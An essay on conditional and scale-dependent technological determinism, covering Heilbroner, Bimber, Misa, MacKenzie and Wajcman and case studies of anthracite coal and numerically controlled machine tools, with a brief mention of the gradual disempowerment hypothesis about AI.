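# Conditional and Scale-Dependent Technological Determinism, and Whether the Gradual Disempowerment Argument About AI Is an Example

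## What is technological determinism, and what lies between its extremes?

Technological determinism is a family of views on which technology develops largely by its own logic and strongly shapes society, including how people work, who governs them, and what they believe. Karl Marx wrote the best-known line on the subject in 1847, "the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord", and added that the steam-mill gives you society with the industrial capitalist. Scholars still disagree about whether he meant this as a law of history. Merritt Roe Smith and Leo Marx's collection *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994) treats the remark as the start of the modern debate.

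Social constructivists take the opposite view, that the choices and interpretations of social groups shape what technologies become and do. The debate has involved historians, philosophers and above all scholars in science and technology studies, the field that studies how science, technology and society shape one another. Most of them now take positions between the two extremes, though those positions vary considerably.

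### Two claims under one name

The phrase "technological determinism" covers two claims that people often confuse. The path claim is that technology follows its own course, in which each step leads to the next and people's wishes have little effect on the direction. The effects claim is that technology determines the structure of the society that uses it.

A person can accept the path claim about the car and reject the effects claim. She may think that nobody steered the car's arrival, because once engineers had light petrol engines, somebody was going to put one on a carriage, and the later improvements followed one from another. She can also point out that Amsterdam and Houston have much the same cars but are very different cities, because their citizens and planners made different decisions about roads, parking and trams. Her neighbour accepts the effects claim and rejects the path claim.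 He thinks the car won because oil companies, road builders and governments backed it, and that with other backers the electric tram might have won instead. But once the car had won, he says, the suburb, the out-of-town supermarket and the long commute had to follow.

The path claim is consistent with the fact that people invent technologies. Its truth depends on whether those people could have chosen differently, or whether anyone in their position would have taken the same next step.

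In its most extreme form, the effects claim implies the path claim. If technology fixed everything about a society, including what its engineers want and what its government will pay for, nothing in that society could turn technology in another direction. The neighbour avoids this conclusion only because he thinks the car fixed some things and left others open.

### Bimber's three senses

The political scientist Bruce Bimber, writing in 1990 and again in Smith and Leo Marx's collection, found scholars using the phrase in three senses. In the norm-based sense, people come to judge technical practice by efficiency and productivity alone, and no longer weigh those standards against political and ethical values. A hospital manager might, for example, buy whichever scanner handles the most patients per hour and consider nothing else about it. Technology then seems to run by itself. In the law-like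 sense (Bimber's word is "nomological"), the state of technology together with the laws of nature allows only one course of social change. Karl Marx's sentence about the mills, read literally, is determinism in this sense. In the looser unintended-consequences sense, technologies escape control because they have effects that nobody planned or foresaw.

Bimber then took both words of the phrase literally. A view counts as technological determinism only if technology is the cause and the effect follows necessarily. Norm-based accounts don't meet the first condition, because they explain outcomes by human attitudes, which people can change. Accounts of unintended consequences don't meet the second, because an effect can be unintended without being inevitable. Only the law-like sense meets both, and only if "technology" means physical artefacts. If the term also covers production processes, such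 as the division of labour on a factory floor, the cause already includes social arrangements, and the claim that technology shapes society becomes partly a claim that society shapes itself.

According to the blog review *Does Technology Drive History?* on The Frailest Thing, Bimber concluded that a theory of history that met this standard would be implausible, and he urged scholars to drop the language of determinism altogether. His argument works well against people who believe history follows strict laws, but less well against everyone else, because hardly any causal claim about societies would meet the demand that only one future be possible. Historians say that wars cause inflation, for example, without meaning that inflation was inevitable. The political scientist Allan Dafoe therefore kept the term in *On Technological Determinism* (2015), using it for claims that put greater emphasis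 on technology's autonomy and its power to shape society, so that determinism comes in degrees.

### From hard to soft

Smith and Leo Marx described the degrees of technological determinism as a range. Hard determinists, at one end, think that technology itself has the power to bring about change, and that people have almost no control over technology or its effects. Soft determinists think that technology is part of a web of social, economic, political and cultural forces, and that people have some control.

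Paragas and Lin (2016), in *Organizing and reframing technological determinism*, quote the media theorist David Gunkel, who defines hard determinism as the view that technology is "the sufficient or necessary condition for social change" and soft determinism as the view that it is a key factor that may help change happen. Gunkel's definition of hard determinism combines two very different claims. If the steam engine is sufficient for the factory system, factories will appear wherever steam engines do, whatever people choose. If it is only necessary, a society cannot have the factory system without steam engines, but it can have the engines and still decline the factories.

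The soft end has the opposite problem, because almost nobody disagrees with it. Most contributors to the 1994 collection settle on some version of the view that technology and society influence each other. They include the economist Robert Heilbroner, its most determinist contributor, who reconsidered his earlier work there. Paragas and Lin go further and treat technological and social determinism as a continuum. That seems right, but a historian cannot tell from a position on a continuum which episodes technology drove and which it did not, and nobody can test a middle view that leaves this open.

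### How "determinist" became an insult

The term "technological determinism" was pejorative from the start. John Durham Peters, in *You Mean My Whole Fallacy Is Wrong* (2017), counts it among the "-isms" that academics invent for their opponents and few people claim for themselves. He traces its first use to the American scholar Harry Elmer Barnes, who wrote in 1925 that he was, "of course", not defending any such theory. Seven years later the sociologist Robert MacIver put the term into a widely used textbook and, Peters reports, named the economist Thorstein Veblen as the doctrine's chief representative. MacIver observed that societies at the same technical level differ widely in culture. This refutes the extreme forms of the doctrine, as he said, but not milder ones, since two countries can keep different religions and family customs while the same machines move both populations off the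 land.

The serious challenge to technological determinism came with the growth of social studies of technology from the 1970s. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker developed a method for such studies and applied it to the bicycle. They began by asking which social groups had a stake in the machine and what each group took it to be. Athletic young men saw the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s as thrilling sports equipment, while many women and older riders saw it as dangerous. Pinch and Bijker called this interpretative flexibility, meaning that an artefact has no single agreed identity while groups still disagree about what it is for. Similarly, makers of the air-filled tyre offered it as a cure for vibration, which sporting cyclists did not regard as a problem. Those cyclists accepted the tyre only when riders using it began to win races,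 and by then they saw it as a way to go faster. The argument died down and the design settled, a stage that Pinch and Bijker called closure.

The bicycle is a strong case against the path claim. In hindsight, it seems to have improved steadily towards the low-wheeled "safety" bicycle, but riders at the time did not agree on what would count as an improvement. The case is much weaker evidence against the effects claim, since Pinch and Bijker were explaining how the bicycle came to be, not how it affected the countries that adopted it. The philosopher Philip Brey, in *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology*, distinguishes strong constructivism, which explains technical change by social factors alone, from a mild form that allows for other factors. A mild constructivist can accept that the safety bicycle, once its design had settled, changed how far ordinary people travelled.

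The dispute was also heated for political reasons. Judy Wajcman, in *TechnoFeminism* (2004), recalls that she and many others entered the field with "a simple polemical purpose", to break the hold of a naive determinism on how people understood technology. In *The social shaping of technology* (1999), MacKenzie and Wajcman objected to the picture of technical change as something people can welcome or protest against but cannot fundamentally alter. On this view, belief in determinism is itself harmful, because citizens who think they cannot steer technology will not try to, and the companies and governments that did make the decisions escape blame. The historian Jill Lepore, whom Peters quotes, has called determinism a "pernicious fallacy" because it lets those decision-makers escape blame.

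Peters thinks the charge of technological determinism now does harm itself. He cites Geoffrey Winthrop-Young's joke that calling someone a technodeterminist is rather like accusing him of "strangling cute puppies", after which nobody feels any need to discuss the matter. Peters has a point, because a belief can have bad political effects and still be true. We therefore can't use the political objection, however reasonable, to decide whether technology drove a given change.

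Dafoe tried to measure how general the hostility to technological determinism is. He searched Google Scholar for "technological determinism" within three leading journals of the field (*Science, Technology & Human Values*, *Social Studies of Science*, and *Technology and Culture*) and took the twenty highest-ranked results from each. Of these 60 references, 25 gave an explicit verdict, and 19 of those (76 percent) were critical. The count supports the general impression, but more than half of the references gave no explicit verdict. The search also found only authors who use the phrase, which people mostly apply to their opponents, so it would miss scholars who make determinist arguments under another name, as well as economists and military historians who publish elsewhere.

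Outside universities, people readily describe technology as a driving force. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) discusses US senator Bernie Sanders's October 2025 video "AI could wipe out the working class". Sanders never uses the term "technological determinism". Someone who agrees with his title accepts a strong claim about AI's effects, but may still believe that voters and legislators could decide what companies build.

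### Two ways to stand in the middle

A scholar who finds the hard view false and the soft view empty can try to say when determinism holds. One approach, conditional determinism, claims that technology drives social change only while stated social conditions hold. Heilbroner argued in 1967 that technology drives social change mainly under capitalism, where markets rather than any authority direct technical development. The historian Thomas Hughes made a related argument about the age of technical systems. He argued that social groups can still shape a young system, such as an early electricity network, but a mature one has so much equipment, debt and trained staff behind it that it acquires what he called momentum.

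The other way to qualify determinism is by scale. The historian Thomas Misa observed in 1988 that determinist accounts cluster at the macro scale of whole societies and are rare at the micro scale of particular people, firms and workshops. He recommended studying the meso scale in between, where industries and standards bodies operate. Scale-dependent determinism is the claim that determinism fits long periods and whole societies but not single workplaces or decisions. "Conditional" and "scale-dependent" are descriptive labels that Heilbroner and Misa did not apply to their own views. Dafoe comes closest, writing of "scope conditions" and counting the scale of analysis as the most prominent one.

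Dafoe's usage is reasonable, but it hides a difference between social conditions and scale. Capitalism is a fact about a society that a revolution or a law can change, whereas scale is a feature of the question a scholar asks. The two restrictions are also logically independent. Someone might hold that the car spreads people out only where land is cheap and planners leave building to the market, but that in those places it does so at every level, so that the region sprawls, the high street empties and each family needs a second car. That claim is conditional but not restricted by scale. Someone else might hold that a century of cars will spread people out in any society, market or planned, although any one street or family could go either way. That claim is scale-dependent but has no social condition. A person can also accept both restrictions, while a believer in Bimber's law-like determinism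 accepts neither.

Conditional and scale-dependent claims need different evidence. A historian can test a conditional claim by comparing societies that differ in the condition, or one society before and after the condition changed. She can test a scale-dependent claim by studying the same episode both in broad outline and in detail. If planned economies with plenty of cars turned out to sprawl as much as market ones, that would refute the claim that the effect depends on markets, but not the claim that it depends on scale.

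Under conditional determinism, people can try to change the outcome by changing the condition. Scale-dependent determinism offers less hope of this, since the overall result may be the same even if each person chooses freely. Dafoe's theory of military-economic adaptationism holds that military and economic competition pushes societies towards whatever technology wins. It has elements of both kinds, because it explains a large-scale pattern by a pressure that might be weaker in other circumstances.

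In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues proposed the hypothesis of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and states step by step as AI replaces their participation. They describe many separate decisions, made under competitive pressure, that add up to an outcome nobody chose, so their argument may be an example of both conditional and scale-dependent determinism.

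## Under what conditions did Heilbroner think machines make history?

In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Heilbroner (1967) gave the best-known version of conditional determinism. He treated Karl Marx's sentence about the mills as a hypothesis and tried to find out how much of it he could keep. He first narrowed the question to whether technology determines the socioeconomic order, setting aside what weapons do to politics, what radio and television do to attitudes, and what machines in general do to the feel of daily life. He asked, for example, whether medieval technology brought about feudalism and whether industrial technology is the necessary and sufficient condition for capitalism.

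Heilbroner split the problem into two questions, which match the path claim and the effects claim. He asked why the steam-mill came after the hand-mill, and how the hand-mill could produce a society with feudal lords and the steam-mill one with capitalists. He gave determinism qualified support on both questions, and the qualifications led him to the conditions under which he thought it held.

### A single road for technology

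Heilbroner believed that the technology of production follows "one and only one grand avenue of advance". On this view, a society must pass through the hand-mill before it can reach the steam-mill, master steam before it can build hydroelectric plants, and live with electricity before it can use nuclear power. He applied the claim only to societies that want to develop and use such technology, so a people content with hand tools is not a counterexample. Hero of Alexandria, who devised a small steam engine in antiquity, is not one either, because nobody around him developed it to drive mills.

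He knew of no empirical studies of the matter, and he offered his evidence only as suggestive. His first evidence was that inventors working separately often arrive at the same device at about the same time, which suggested to him that they work along a common frontier of knowledge. He also cited a count by the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan of inventions that came in clusters, including 21 basically different means of flying and four ways to make uranium explosive.

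Clusters of simultaneous inventions are odd evidence for a single path, though. Twenty-one ways of flying show that many people wanted to fly and that nature allowed many ways to do it. In their *Introductory essay* to *The social shaping of technology*, MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999) note that William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas argued from simultaneity in 1922, when they asked, "Given the boat and the steam engine, is not the steamboat inevitable?" MacKenzie and Wajcman object that historians who look closely at apparently identical inventions find important differences between them.

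Heilbroner's next piece of evidence was that technology does not advance in leaps. Nobody experimented with electricity in 1500 or tried to draw power from the atom in 1700, and most advances look like small additions to what people could already do. This rules out histories with sudden leaps, but not ones in which technology developed gradually in a different direction.

Finally, Heilbroner thought technology was predictable. He suggested that many scientists would be willing to say in general terms what technology will be capable of in twenty-five or even fifty years. Their willingness to forecast is weak evidence of predictability without a record of success, and Heilbroner cited a catalogue of forecasters' mistakes. Even a good record would be ambiguous, since engineers and investors who believe a forecast may work to fulfil it.

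His better argument is that an age's knowledge and material competence limit what it can build. People can use technology well short of what their knowledge allows, as they did with the medieval hand-mill, but they can hardly go beyond it. They also need the material competence to make the parts. A useful steam engine requires large iron cylinders cast with tolerable accuracy, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton had great difficulty getting a piston to fit. On this account, Charles Babbage's calculating machine failed because he designed it before industry was able to build it. Many other industries must also be able to change their products to suit a new product, which takes specialised firms and therefore a large stock of capital. Societies accumulate capital slowly, so Heilbroner counted accumulation as a separate limit on the pace of technology.

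These constraints establish that some things must come before others, but not that only one thing can come next. A steam engine needs accurate cylinders, so accurate casting and boring must come first, but a society that has mastered them could go on to build several different machines and might never bother with some of them. Heilbroner's own example of hydroelectric power illustrates this. A hydroelectric plant uses no steam, but it needs turbines, generators and a heavy metalworking industry, and in the first industrial countries the makers of steam engines had helped build that industry. That explains why water-driven generators came after steam-mills there, but not why they had to come after them everywhere.

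Missile development also provides direct evidence of branching. After the Second World War, American and Soviet engineers both started from the German V-2. The Americans had captured examples and most of the design team, while the Soviets built replicas with help from some of the designers. But MacKenzie and Wajcman report that the two countries went on to develop significantly different missiles. Heilbroner could fairly reply that both countries built long-range missiles, and that he never meant the path of technology to be that narrow. In a footnote on whether scientific knowledge has stages, he suggested that Greece, China, the Arab world and the modern West had followed roughly parallel courses, if one looks to "broad outlines and not to inner detail". So he had already restricted part of his argument by scale, although the restriction he is known for is social.

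### What a mill requires of its workers

Heilbroner then asked what a given technology does to the society that uses it, and confined his answer to the organisation of production. Each technology needs a particular kind of labour force. The hand-mill, which he took to represent late medieval technology in general, needed skilled or semiskilled craftsmen, who worked at home or in a small workshop at hours that varied with the season. The steam-mill needed less skilled operatives, who could work only at the factory and only while the machinery was running. Electronics needed a higher proportion of skilled attendants, and he expected automation to change the mix of skills again and perhaps drastically reduce the labour required.

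Heilbroner also thought that a technology needs a certain kind of supervision. Masters and workers in an eighteenth-century workshop had a quite different relationship from managers and workers in a nineteenth-century factory, and the semi-automated plant of the 1960s was organized differently again. He thought that more intricate processes needed more elaborate internal controls.

Heilbroner did not think that machines determine whether a society is capitalist. The Soviet Union called itself socialist but used much the same machines as old-fashioned capitalism. He remarked that Marx would have been closer to the truth if he had written that the steam-mill gives you society with the industrial manager, rather than the industrial capitalist. Similarly, he thought that knowing what machines would exist in fifty years would tell us little about politics. The society of the computer might be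 led by capitalists or commissars, but it would certainly have "the technician and the bureaucrat".

Heilbroner qualified even this restricted claim. He quoted Gilfillan's complaint that engineers credit the typewriter with bringing women into offices, though Japan had women office workers with almost no help from typewriters. He also granted that designers consider workers' education and cost, so machines reflect the social relations of work as well as shape them.

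The history of cotton spinning illustrates the difficulty. In *Marx and the Machine*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1984) draws on William Lazonick's research into the self-acting mule, an automatic spinning machine whose promoters expected it to break the power of skilled spinners. It did not do so in Lancashire, where the spinners stayed on as "minders" of the new mules, built a strong union, won standard wage lists and kept a fair degree of control over their work. When New England mill owners later turned to a different machine, the ring spinner, people recommended it as a way to curb the mule minders.

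The Lancashire minders still worked in a factory, at the factory's hours, beside machinery that someone else owned. Heilbroner's profile of requirements fits that much of their situation, but it doesn't predict who would win a dispute on the factory floor. MacKenzie mentions the critic Raymond Williams's suggestion that "to determine" can mean either to compel or to set limits, as the terms of a lease fix when it ends. The evidence on spinning supports at most the second sense, in which machines limit how work is organised but leave room for a good deal of struggle.

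### High capitalism and low socialism

Heilbroner then took up three objections he had put off, treating them as qualifications. First, technical progress is a social activity, which some societies pursue and others don't. The classical Chinese, for example, developed great technical expertise in some fields but neglected it in production, and he admitted that we know extremely little about why. Second, the direction of progress responds to rewards. Makers in France and then in England tried interchangeable parts, but neither government nor customers took enough interest for the system to take root. It succeeded in America because the government supported it, labour was expensive and there were no guild traditions in the way. Third, a new machine has to suit the economy it enters. Owners have little use for labour-saving machinery where labour is cheap, or for mass production where there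 is no mass market, and slavery seems generally to have discouraged the use of machines.

After these concessions, Heilbroner no longer treated technology as the prime mover of history. He called it a mediating factor, which both affects society and is affected by it, and he identified the period since 1700 in Western society as the one in which it was plainly a major force.

Three things had changed there. First, a market system based on private property had emerged and, for the first time, systematically turned people's inventiveness towards production. Heilbroner was willing to reverse Marx here, and wrote that the rising inventor-manufacturer gave us the steam-mill. Second, the market governed which improvements firms adopted and how their effects spread, so technical change looked like an impersonal force, and laissez-faire ideology weakened the political control that might have softened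 it. Third, science became an independent source of new technology.

Heilbroner thought technology drives history under some forms of socialism as well as under capitalism, though readers often shorten his conclusion to cover only capitalism or market economies. He extended it to "a socialism based on maximizing production or minimizing costs", and he assigned the problem to an epoch of "high capitalism and low socialism", apparently meaning mature capitalism and early socialism. His reasoning does not depend on who owns the factories, because planners who tell every plant to produce as much as possible, or as cheaply as possible, have committed themselves to whichever machine does that.

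Heilbroner's condition is also narrower than "markets" because it requires both that the forces of technical change be unleashed and that the means of controlling them be rudimentary. A market economy whose government could steer technology firmly would not meet it. In 1967 he thought that society was surrendering less to the market but becoming more subservient to science, and he expected a more organised and deliberately controlled society to follow. He concluded that determinism would remain a problem until public control of technology was far greater than any that then existed.

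Soviet industry is a hard case for the socialist part of this claim. MacKenzie and Wajcman describe how central planners rewarded managers for meeting quarterly output targets. Managers welcomed small improvements, but a new product or a major refit of the plant put the quarter's target at risk for little reward. Reforms in 1965 tied rewards more closely to profit. But officials still set prices, so managers earned most by continuing to make old products whose costs had fallen far below the official price, and innovation slowed.

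Heilbroner might answer that a manager who protects this quarter's figures is not really maximising production. I think that's fair, but it makes his condition more demanding than it first appears. It requires that somebody gain by adopting the better machine or lose by ignoring it, not just that a society proclaim output as its goal.

### A machine that costs 100 a year

For example, a machine that costs 100 a year, including repairs and fuel, and does the work of two people saves money only if the yearly wage is above 50. At a wage of 40, two workers cost 80, so an owner who buys the machine loses 20 a year, while at a wage of 60 they cost 120, so he saves 20. The machine can therefore spread in a high-wage country but not in a low-wage one, even if engineers in both understand it equally well. The economic historian H. J. Habakkuk argued along these lines in 1962 that expensive labour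 gave nineteenth-century Americans a stronger reason than the British to look for labour-saving inventions, although other historians have disputed this.

Wages may also differ within one factory. If the owner pays men 60 and women 40, he will mechanise the men's tasks but not the women's. MacKenzie and Wajcman suggest that unequal pay shapes technology in this way, and MacKenzie gives a likely example from Ruth Schwartz Cowan's work on American industry. Garment makers did not mechanise beyond the sewing machine, in large part because successive waves of immigrant women had already learned to sew at home, at no expense to their employers.

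Suppose the owner has a rival, the wage is 60, and each of them sells the same output for 120, which just covers the pay of two workers (ignoring all other costs). The rival buys the machine and lowers his price until the output brings in 110. He still makes 10 a year, while the first owner, matching that price, loses 10 a year for as long as he keeps his workers at the same wage. The first owner can buy the machine, close down, or persuade the workers to take less. If they accept 50 each, the machine would no longer save him anything, so competition from it has cut their pay by a sixth even if he never buys it. At a wage of 40, a rival who installed the machine would be at a disadvantage, because he would spend 100 on work that others get done for 80.

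An owner who doesn't minimise cost may ignore all this. MacKenzie and Wajcman cite the French view that work must be found for as many people as possible, and note that people in France praised the brocade loom as late as 1784 because it employed twice as many workers as the loom for plain cloth. An owner who thinks like that will keep two workers at 60 and consider the extra 20 well spent. He can act on these values and keep the machine out only while a subsidy, a tariff or his own wealth protects him from his rival.

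Another owner might buy the machine even when it isn't profitable. In Chicago in the 1880s, Cyrus McCormick II installed pneumatic moulding machines in his agricultural machinery plant. Unskilled workers could run them, but the castings were worse than before and cost more. He abandoned the machines after three years. By then, according to the account MacKenzie takes from Langdon Winner, he had used them to destroy the moulders' union.

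The example can cover an employer who uses a more expensive machine to break a union. Suppose he employs two workers at a wage of 40 a year each, and expects the union to raise the wage to 60 in three years unless he breaks it. The machine costs 100 a year to run, 20 more than the workers, so over three years he spends an extra 60. If the union collapses, he can go back to paying workers 80 a year instead of 120, and he recovers the 60 in eighteen months. He has then minimised his costs over a longer period, but the wage, which the simple calculation took as given, is now something he is trying to control.

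The figures also assume that the owner knows the machine will cost 100. MacKenzie and Wajcman point out that the costs and profits that matter in technical innovation lie in the future, and that people gain or lose from their guesses only afterwards, through market competition. If repairs bring the yearly cost to 130, the owner who bought the machine at a wage of 60 loses 10 a year. Heilbroner's automatic process therefore consists of many estimates, some of them wrong, and is more believable as an account of an industry over decades than of any one purchase.

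Heilbroner returned to the subject in "Technological Determinism Revisited", which appeared beside a reprint of the 1967 essay in the collection edited by Smith and Leo Marx. There he moved closer to soft determinism and identified economic maximising as the link between machines and society. A new machine changes what things cost and what people can earn. If most people try to get the largest return for the least outlay, they respond to those changes in much the same way, and their separate responses alter the social order in a roughly predictable direction.

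This fills a gap in the earlier essay, where Heilbroner said that technical change takes on an automatic aspect under the market but said little about how people must behave for that to happen. It also makes his determinism easier to attack. Maximising is a habit that people can have to different degrees, and by Bimber's strict standard, a theory in which machines change society through people's attitudes to gain is not technological determinism.

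### Is the cause technological or social?

Heilbroner's claim about markets and cost-minimising socialism does not depend on his claim that technology develops in a fixed sequence, so the weaknesses of the second claim do little harm to the first. A historian who thinks technology could have developed in several orders can still accept everything in the wage example, since an owner with a rival must respond to a cheaper machine however it came to exist.

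Both claims apply when several next steps are technically possible. MacKenzie and Wajcman retell Thomas Hughes's study of hydrogenation, which combines chemicals with hydrogen at high temperature and pressure. The German firm I. G. Farben and its predecessors used it to make ammonia, then wood alcohol, then petrol from coal. The American firm Du Pont adopted synthetic processes for ammonia and wood alcohol, but did not see petrol as the natural next step. The German state wanted to be independent of foreign raw materials in wartime, and Du Pont worked in a very different environment. Neither firm departed from the technical order, so the case is consistent with Heilbroner's sequence, but that order did not determine how far each firm would go.

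A more serious objection is that the phrase "the market adopts it" already refers to a social cause. MacKenzie points out that anyone who calls technology the prime mover needs the path claim (which he calls the autonomy of technical change) as well as the effects claim, because a prime mover can't be a product of social forces. Heilbroner gave up the path claim when he credited the steam-mill to the inventor-manufacturer.

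MacKenzie thinks Marx gave it up too. He calls the line about the mills misleading and contrasts it with the long discussion of machinery in the first volume of *Capital*, where Marx starts the history of the machine with merchants turning impoverished spinners and weavers into employees. They often went on working at home with the same kind of wheel or loom, but the merchant now owned the tools, the yarn and the cloth. Their social position had changed drastically without any change in their technique.

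The new employers found such workers hard to manage, since many stayed away on Mondays and some kept back part of the yarn. Gathering them under one roof made supervision easier. Dividing the work into small tasks then made labour cheaper, and the wire for a needle might pass through the hands of 72 or even 92 specialised workers. But production still depended on manual skill, and skilled workers could resist. Marx brings in the machine only at this stage, as a mechanism that does with its own tools what the worker used to do by hand. In this account, social relations shaped the technology. MacKenzie also cites the historian Marc Bloch's finding that feudal lords tried to suppress hand-mills because centralised water-mills made it easier to collect their dues. On that evidence, Marx's aphorism reverses the relationship between the feudal lord and the hand-mill.

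MacKenzie calls Marx's account a theory of the causes of change, not settled history, and notes that mechanisation was slow and that work at home never disappeared. People in early nineteenth-century Britain widely agreed that strikes were a major reason for inventions, but he warns against taking the inventors and their admirers at their word. The order of events in textiles is the more secure part of the argument, because if wage labour came before the machines, the machines did not create it.

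The wage example depends on the same thing. The threshold of 50 applies only to an employer who can dismiss workers. A family that weaves on its own loom has no wages to save, so it would have to ask whether it could sell twice as much cloth. The objection is therefore right that the market is part of the cause, and so is the wage relation behind it.

This defeats a determinism in which technology is the only independent force, but I don't think it defeats a conditional one. If owners in one country minimise costs and the wage stays at 60 for a century, they dismiss workers when a machine that costs 100 appears. The machine's arrival explains why this happened in that decade and not earlier. If two countries both know about the machine, but the wage is 60 in one and 40 in the other, the machine can't explain why only one of them mechanises. Whether technology or society looks like the cause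 depends on which of them varies in the comparison. Heilbroner's conditions describe a period in which social arrangements stayed fairly constant while the machines kept changing.

MacKenzie and Wajcman describe nearly the same mechanism as Heilbroner. They say that market competition forces firms to keep changing their technology to survive. They conclude that technology is inextricably part of society, while Heilbroner concluded that machines are a major historic force, but much of this disagreement is about the label.

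Whether machines develop independently of their owners remains in dispute. MacKenzie reports David Noble's study of two methods for automating machine tools. Record-playback left a skilled machinist in control of speeds and cuts, while numerical control gave that control to management. An engineer central to both systems described this as the advantage of numerical control, and Noble suggests that it helps explain why the method won. Managers still needed experienced machinists, because metal flexes, drills wander and cutters wear down. Employers' preferences had helped decide between two methods with different consequences for the people on the shop floor.

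An individual owner can do little about any of this. When a catalogue offers a machine at 100 a year and a rival has already ordered one, he takes the technology as given. It is not a given for his industry as a whole, because the machine came partly out of the industry's own disputes with its workers.

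## Why does determinism look true from afar and false up close?

In the case of the owner and his catalogue, a wider view shows more human influence over technology. Historians more often report the opposite, that machines seem to drive events when seen from a distance and people seem to drive them when seen up close.

Misa described this pattern in *How Machines Make History, and How Historians (and Others) Help Them to Do So* (1988), a survey of about ten years of writing on technology. The philosophers were the most enthusiastic determinists. Historians ranged from business historians, who thought technology had shaped the structure of the modern company, to labour historians, who described workers blunting, changing or rejecting the machines that managers tried to introduce. Urban historians and historians of physical science and of technology fell in between.

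Misa thought academic field was only part of the explanation. He mainly argued that the writers who gave technology a causal role in history were the ones who took a macro perspective. He also made the stronger claim that such a role "is not possible" in a micro study. If he was right, a historian learns very little from finding no technological cause in a single workshop, much as one family's births would not be enough to work out a country's birth rate.

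The stronger claim seems to go too far. A mine that floods when its pumps fail has to close, whoever owns it, and a historian of that one mine would be right to say so. Philip Scranton, who like Misa wrote a chapter for Smith and Leo Marx's collection, wanted historians to look for "local determinations" instead of sweeping ones. That advice would make little sense if close study could never find any. Macro history need not be determinist either. Brian Martin, who reviewed the collection, describes a chapter in which Peter Perdue examines farming in China, medieval Western Europe and eighteenth-century Russia. Perdue rejects every explanation that relies on a single driving force, including technology, and argues that several factors reinforced one another.

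So the pattern is a tendency among scholars, with exceptions. Misa wrote that machines are mostly mute, and that historians and others decide how far technology counts as an independent force. He did not say that machines have power over whole societies and lose it inside workshops. Scholars also choose their scale, perhaps to suit what they already believe, since a historian who thinks workers matter has good reason to study them. A survey of finished books can't separate the effect of scale from the effect of the author's convictions, so it helps to look at the same events at both scales.

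### Coal in a region and in one town

In *Anthracite Coal and the Beginnings of the Industrial Revolution* (1972), the business historian Alfred Chandler argued that anthracite, or hard coal, explained when and where the factory system spread in the United States. By a factory he meant a set of machines running from a single source of power, with a large permanent workforce who did routine, subdivided tasks and lived entirely on their wages. From the 1830s the mines of eastern Pennsylvania supplied cheap fuel for furnaces and steam engines, and factories followed. *The Visible Hand* (1977) explained the modern company in a similar way, arguing that railways, telegraphs and fast machinery let firms handle so many goods that only a hierarchy of salaried managers could coordinate the flow. Twenty years later, the historian Richard John sorted the response to that book into champions, critics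 and outright sceptics.

Winpenny (1979), in *Hard Data on Hard Coal*, checked the argument about anthracite against one Pennsylvania town, Lancaster. Apart from its cotton mills, the town's best example of a large enterprise was Henry Leman's rifle factory, which had 62 employees in 1860. According to the 1850 manuscript census, Leman spent $9,792 on wages, $4,500 on bar iron, $750 on brass, $500 on wood for gunstocks and $225 on anthracite. Fuel therefore made up 1.43 percent of his spending on labour and materials. Winpenny calculated that burning bituminous (soft) coal instead would have raised this to 1.67 percent, a difference of less than $40 a year on a total of nearly $15,800.

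Lancaster's steam users did prefer anthracite, and the number of their engines grew from nine in 1850 to twenty-four in 1860. But Winpenny also credited a promoter, Charles Tillinghast James, with an extraordinary role in bringing steam cotton mills to the town. Newspapers reported enthusiastic crowds at public meetings about the mills. Lancaster businessmen who toured the New England mills in 1845 noticed that Newburyport, like their own town, had a surplus of women, and presumably saw a supply of mill workers.

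Winpenny's figures are good evidence that the price of fuel did not decide whether Lancaster had a rifle factory, but weaker evidence about Chandler's claim concerning the whole region. The census entry for coal covers only what Leman burned himself, and he spent twenty times as much on iron. If anthracite made iron cheaper, he would have gained without the saving appearing under fuel. To find out, a historian would have to look beyond the factory and study iron prices across the Northeast. *Getting it right the first time*, a later defence of Chandler, shows that detailed research can correct a macro account without overturning it. It keeps the basic elements of his theory of the large company but uses other historians' work to change the order in which managerial practices developed.

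### Who paid for numerical control

The history of automatic machine tools also looks different at the two scales. Machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, cut metal into parts. From a distance, their automation follows a technical logic. New sensing devices and motors from the Second World War could control motion precisely, engineers used them to run machine tools from tape, and factories changed as a result. In the late 1960s the sociologist Earl Lundgren observed planning and control moving from the shop floor to the office in the larger plants. Smaller firms, which made up 83 percent of the metalworking industry in 1971, had trouble affording the equipment. A determinist would conclude that the new machines strengthened big companies and their managers.

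In *Social choice in machine design*, Noble (1979) asked why the machines took the form they did. Two methods competed after the war, and record-playback came first. General Electric, the toolmaker Gisholt and a few smaller firms developed it in 1946 and 1947. A skilled machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded his movements on magnetic tape, and the machine then repeated them.

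Numerical control began with John Parsons, a Michigan subcontractor who made helicopter rotor blades for companies supplying the air force. Programmers turn the engineer's drawing into numerical instructions, so no machinist has to make a first part. Parsons sold the idea to the air force in 1949, and in 1952 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) demonstrated a working numerically controlled milling machine.

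The air force and MIT campaigned until 1953 to interest toolmakers and aircraft companies in numerical control, but only one firm, Giddings and Lewis, was willing to invest its own money. In 1955 the technology's promoters persuaded the air force to change its order for a stockpile of machine tools, replacing machines that traced a template with numerically controlled ones. The air force paid to buy, install and maintain more than a hundred of them in its contractors' factories, and paid the contractors to learn how to use them. By 1959 the military had spent at least $62 million on the technology. Toolmakers increased their research spending eightfold between 1951 and 1957, but they were competing to meet the air force's performance requirements and had no reason to make the machines cheap, which helps explain why small firms later found them so hard to buy.

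The software had a similar history. The air force wanted a single programming language that could direct a cutting tool along five axes and that all its contractors could share. It chose APT (Automatically Programmed Tools), which an MIT team had developed. Many aircraft plants already had simpler languages that worked, and their staff resisted APT, but senior managers enforced it because they wanted air force contracts. According to Noble, this held back simpler languages for a decade.

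Noble thought the air force's money and the managers' wish for control had both shaped the design of numerical control. He added that the design did not determine what happened in the plants, which depended on the relative strength of managers and workers and often differed from what the designers expected. The sociologist Patrice Flichy agrees that numerical control did not win by being more reliable or easier to introduce.

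The evidence on who paid for numerical control is strong, and makes it hard to believe that the technology won on its merits alone. But nobody gave record-playback the same guaranteed market of a hundred machines, so nobody knows whether it would have suited the complicated wing sections that the air force needed, or whether managers would later have replaced it anyway.

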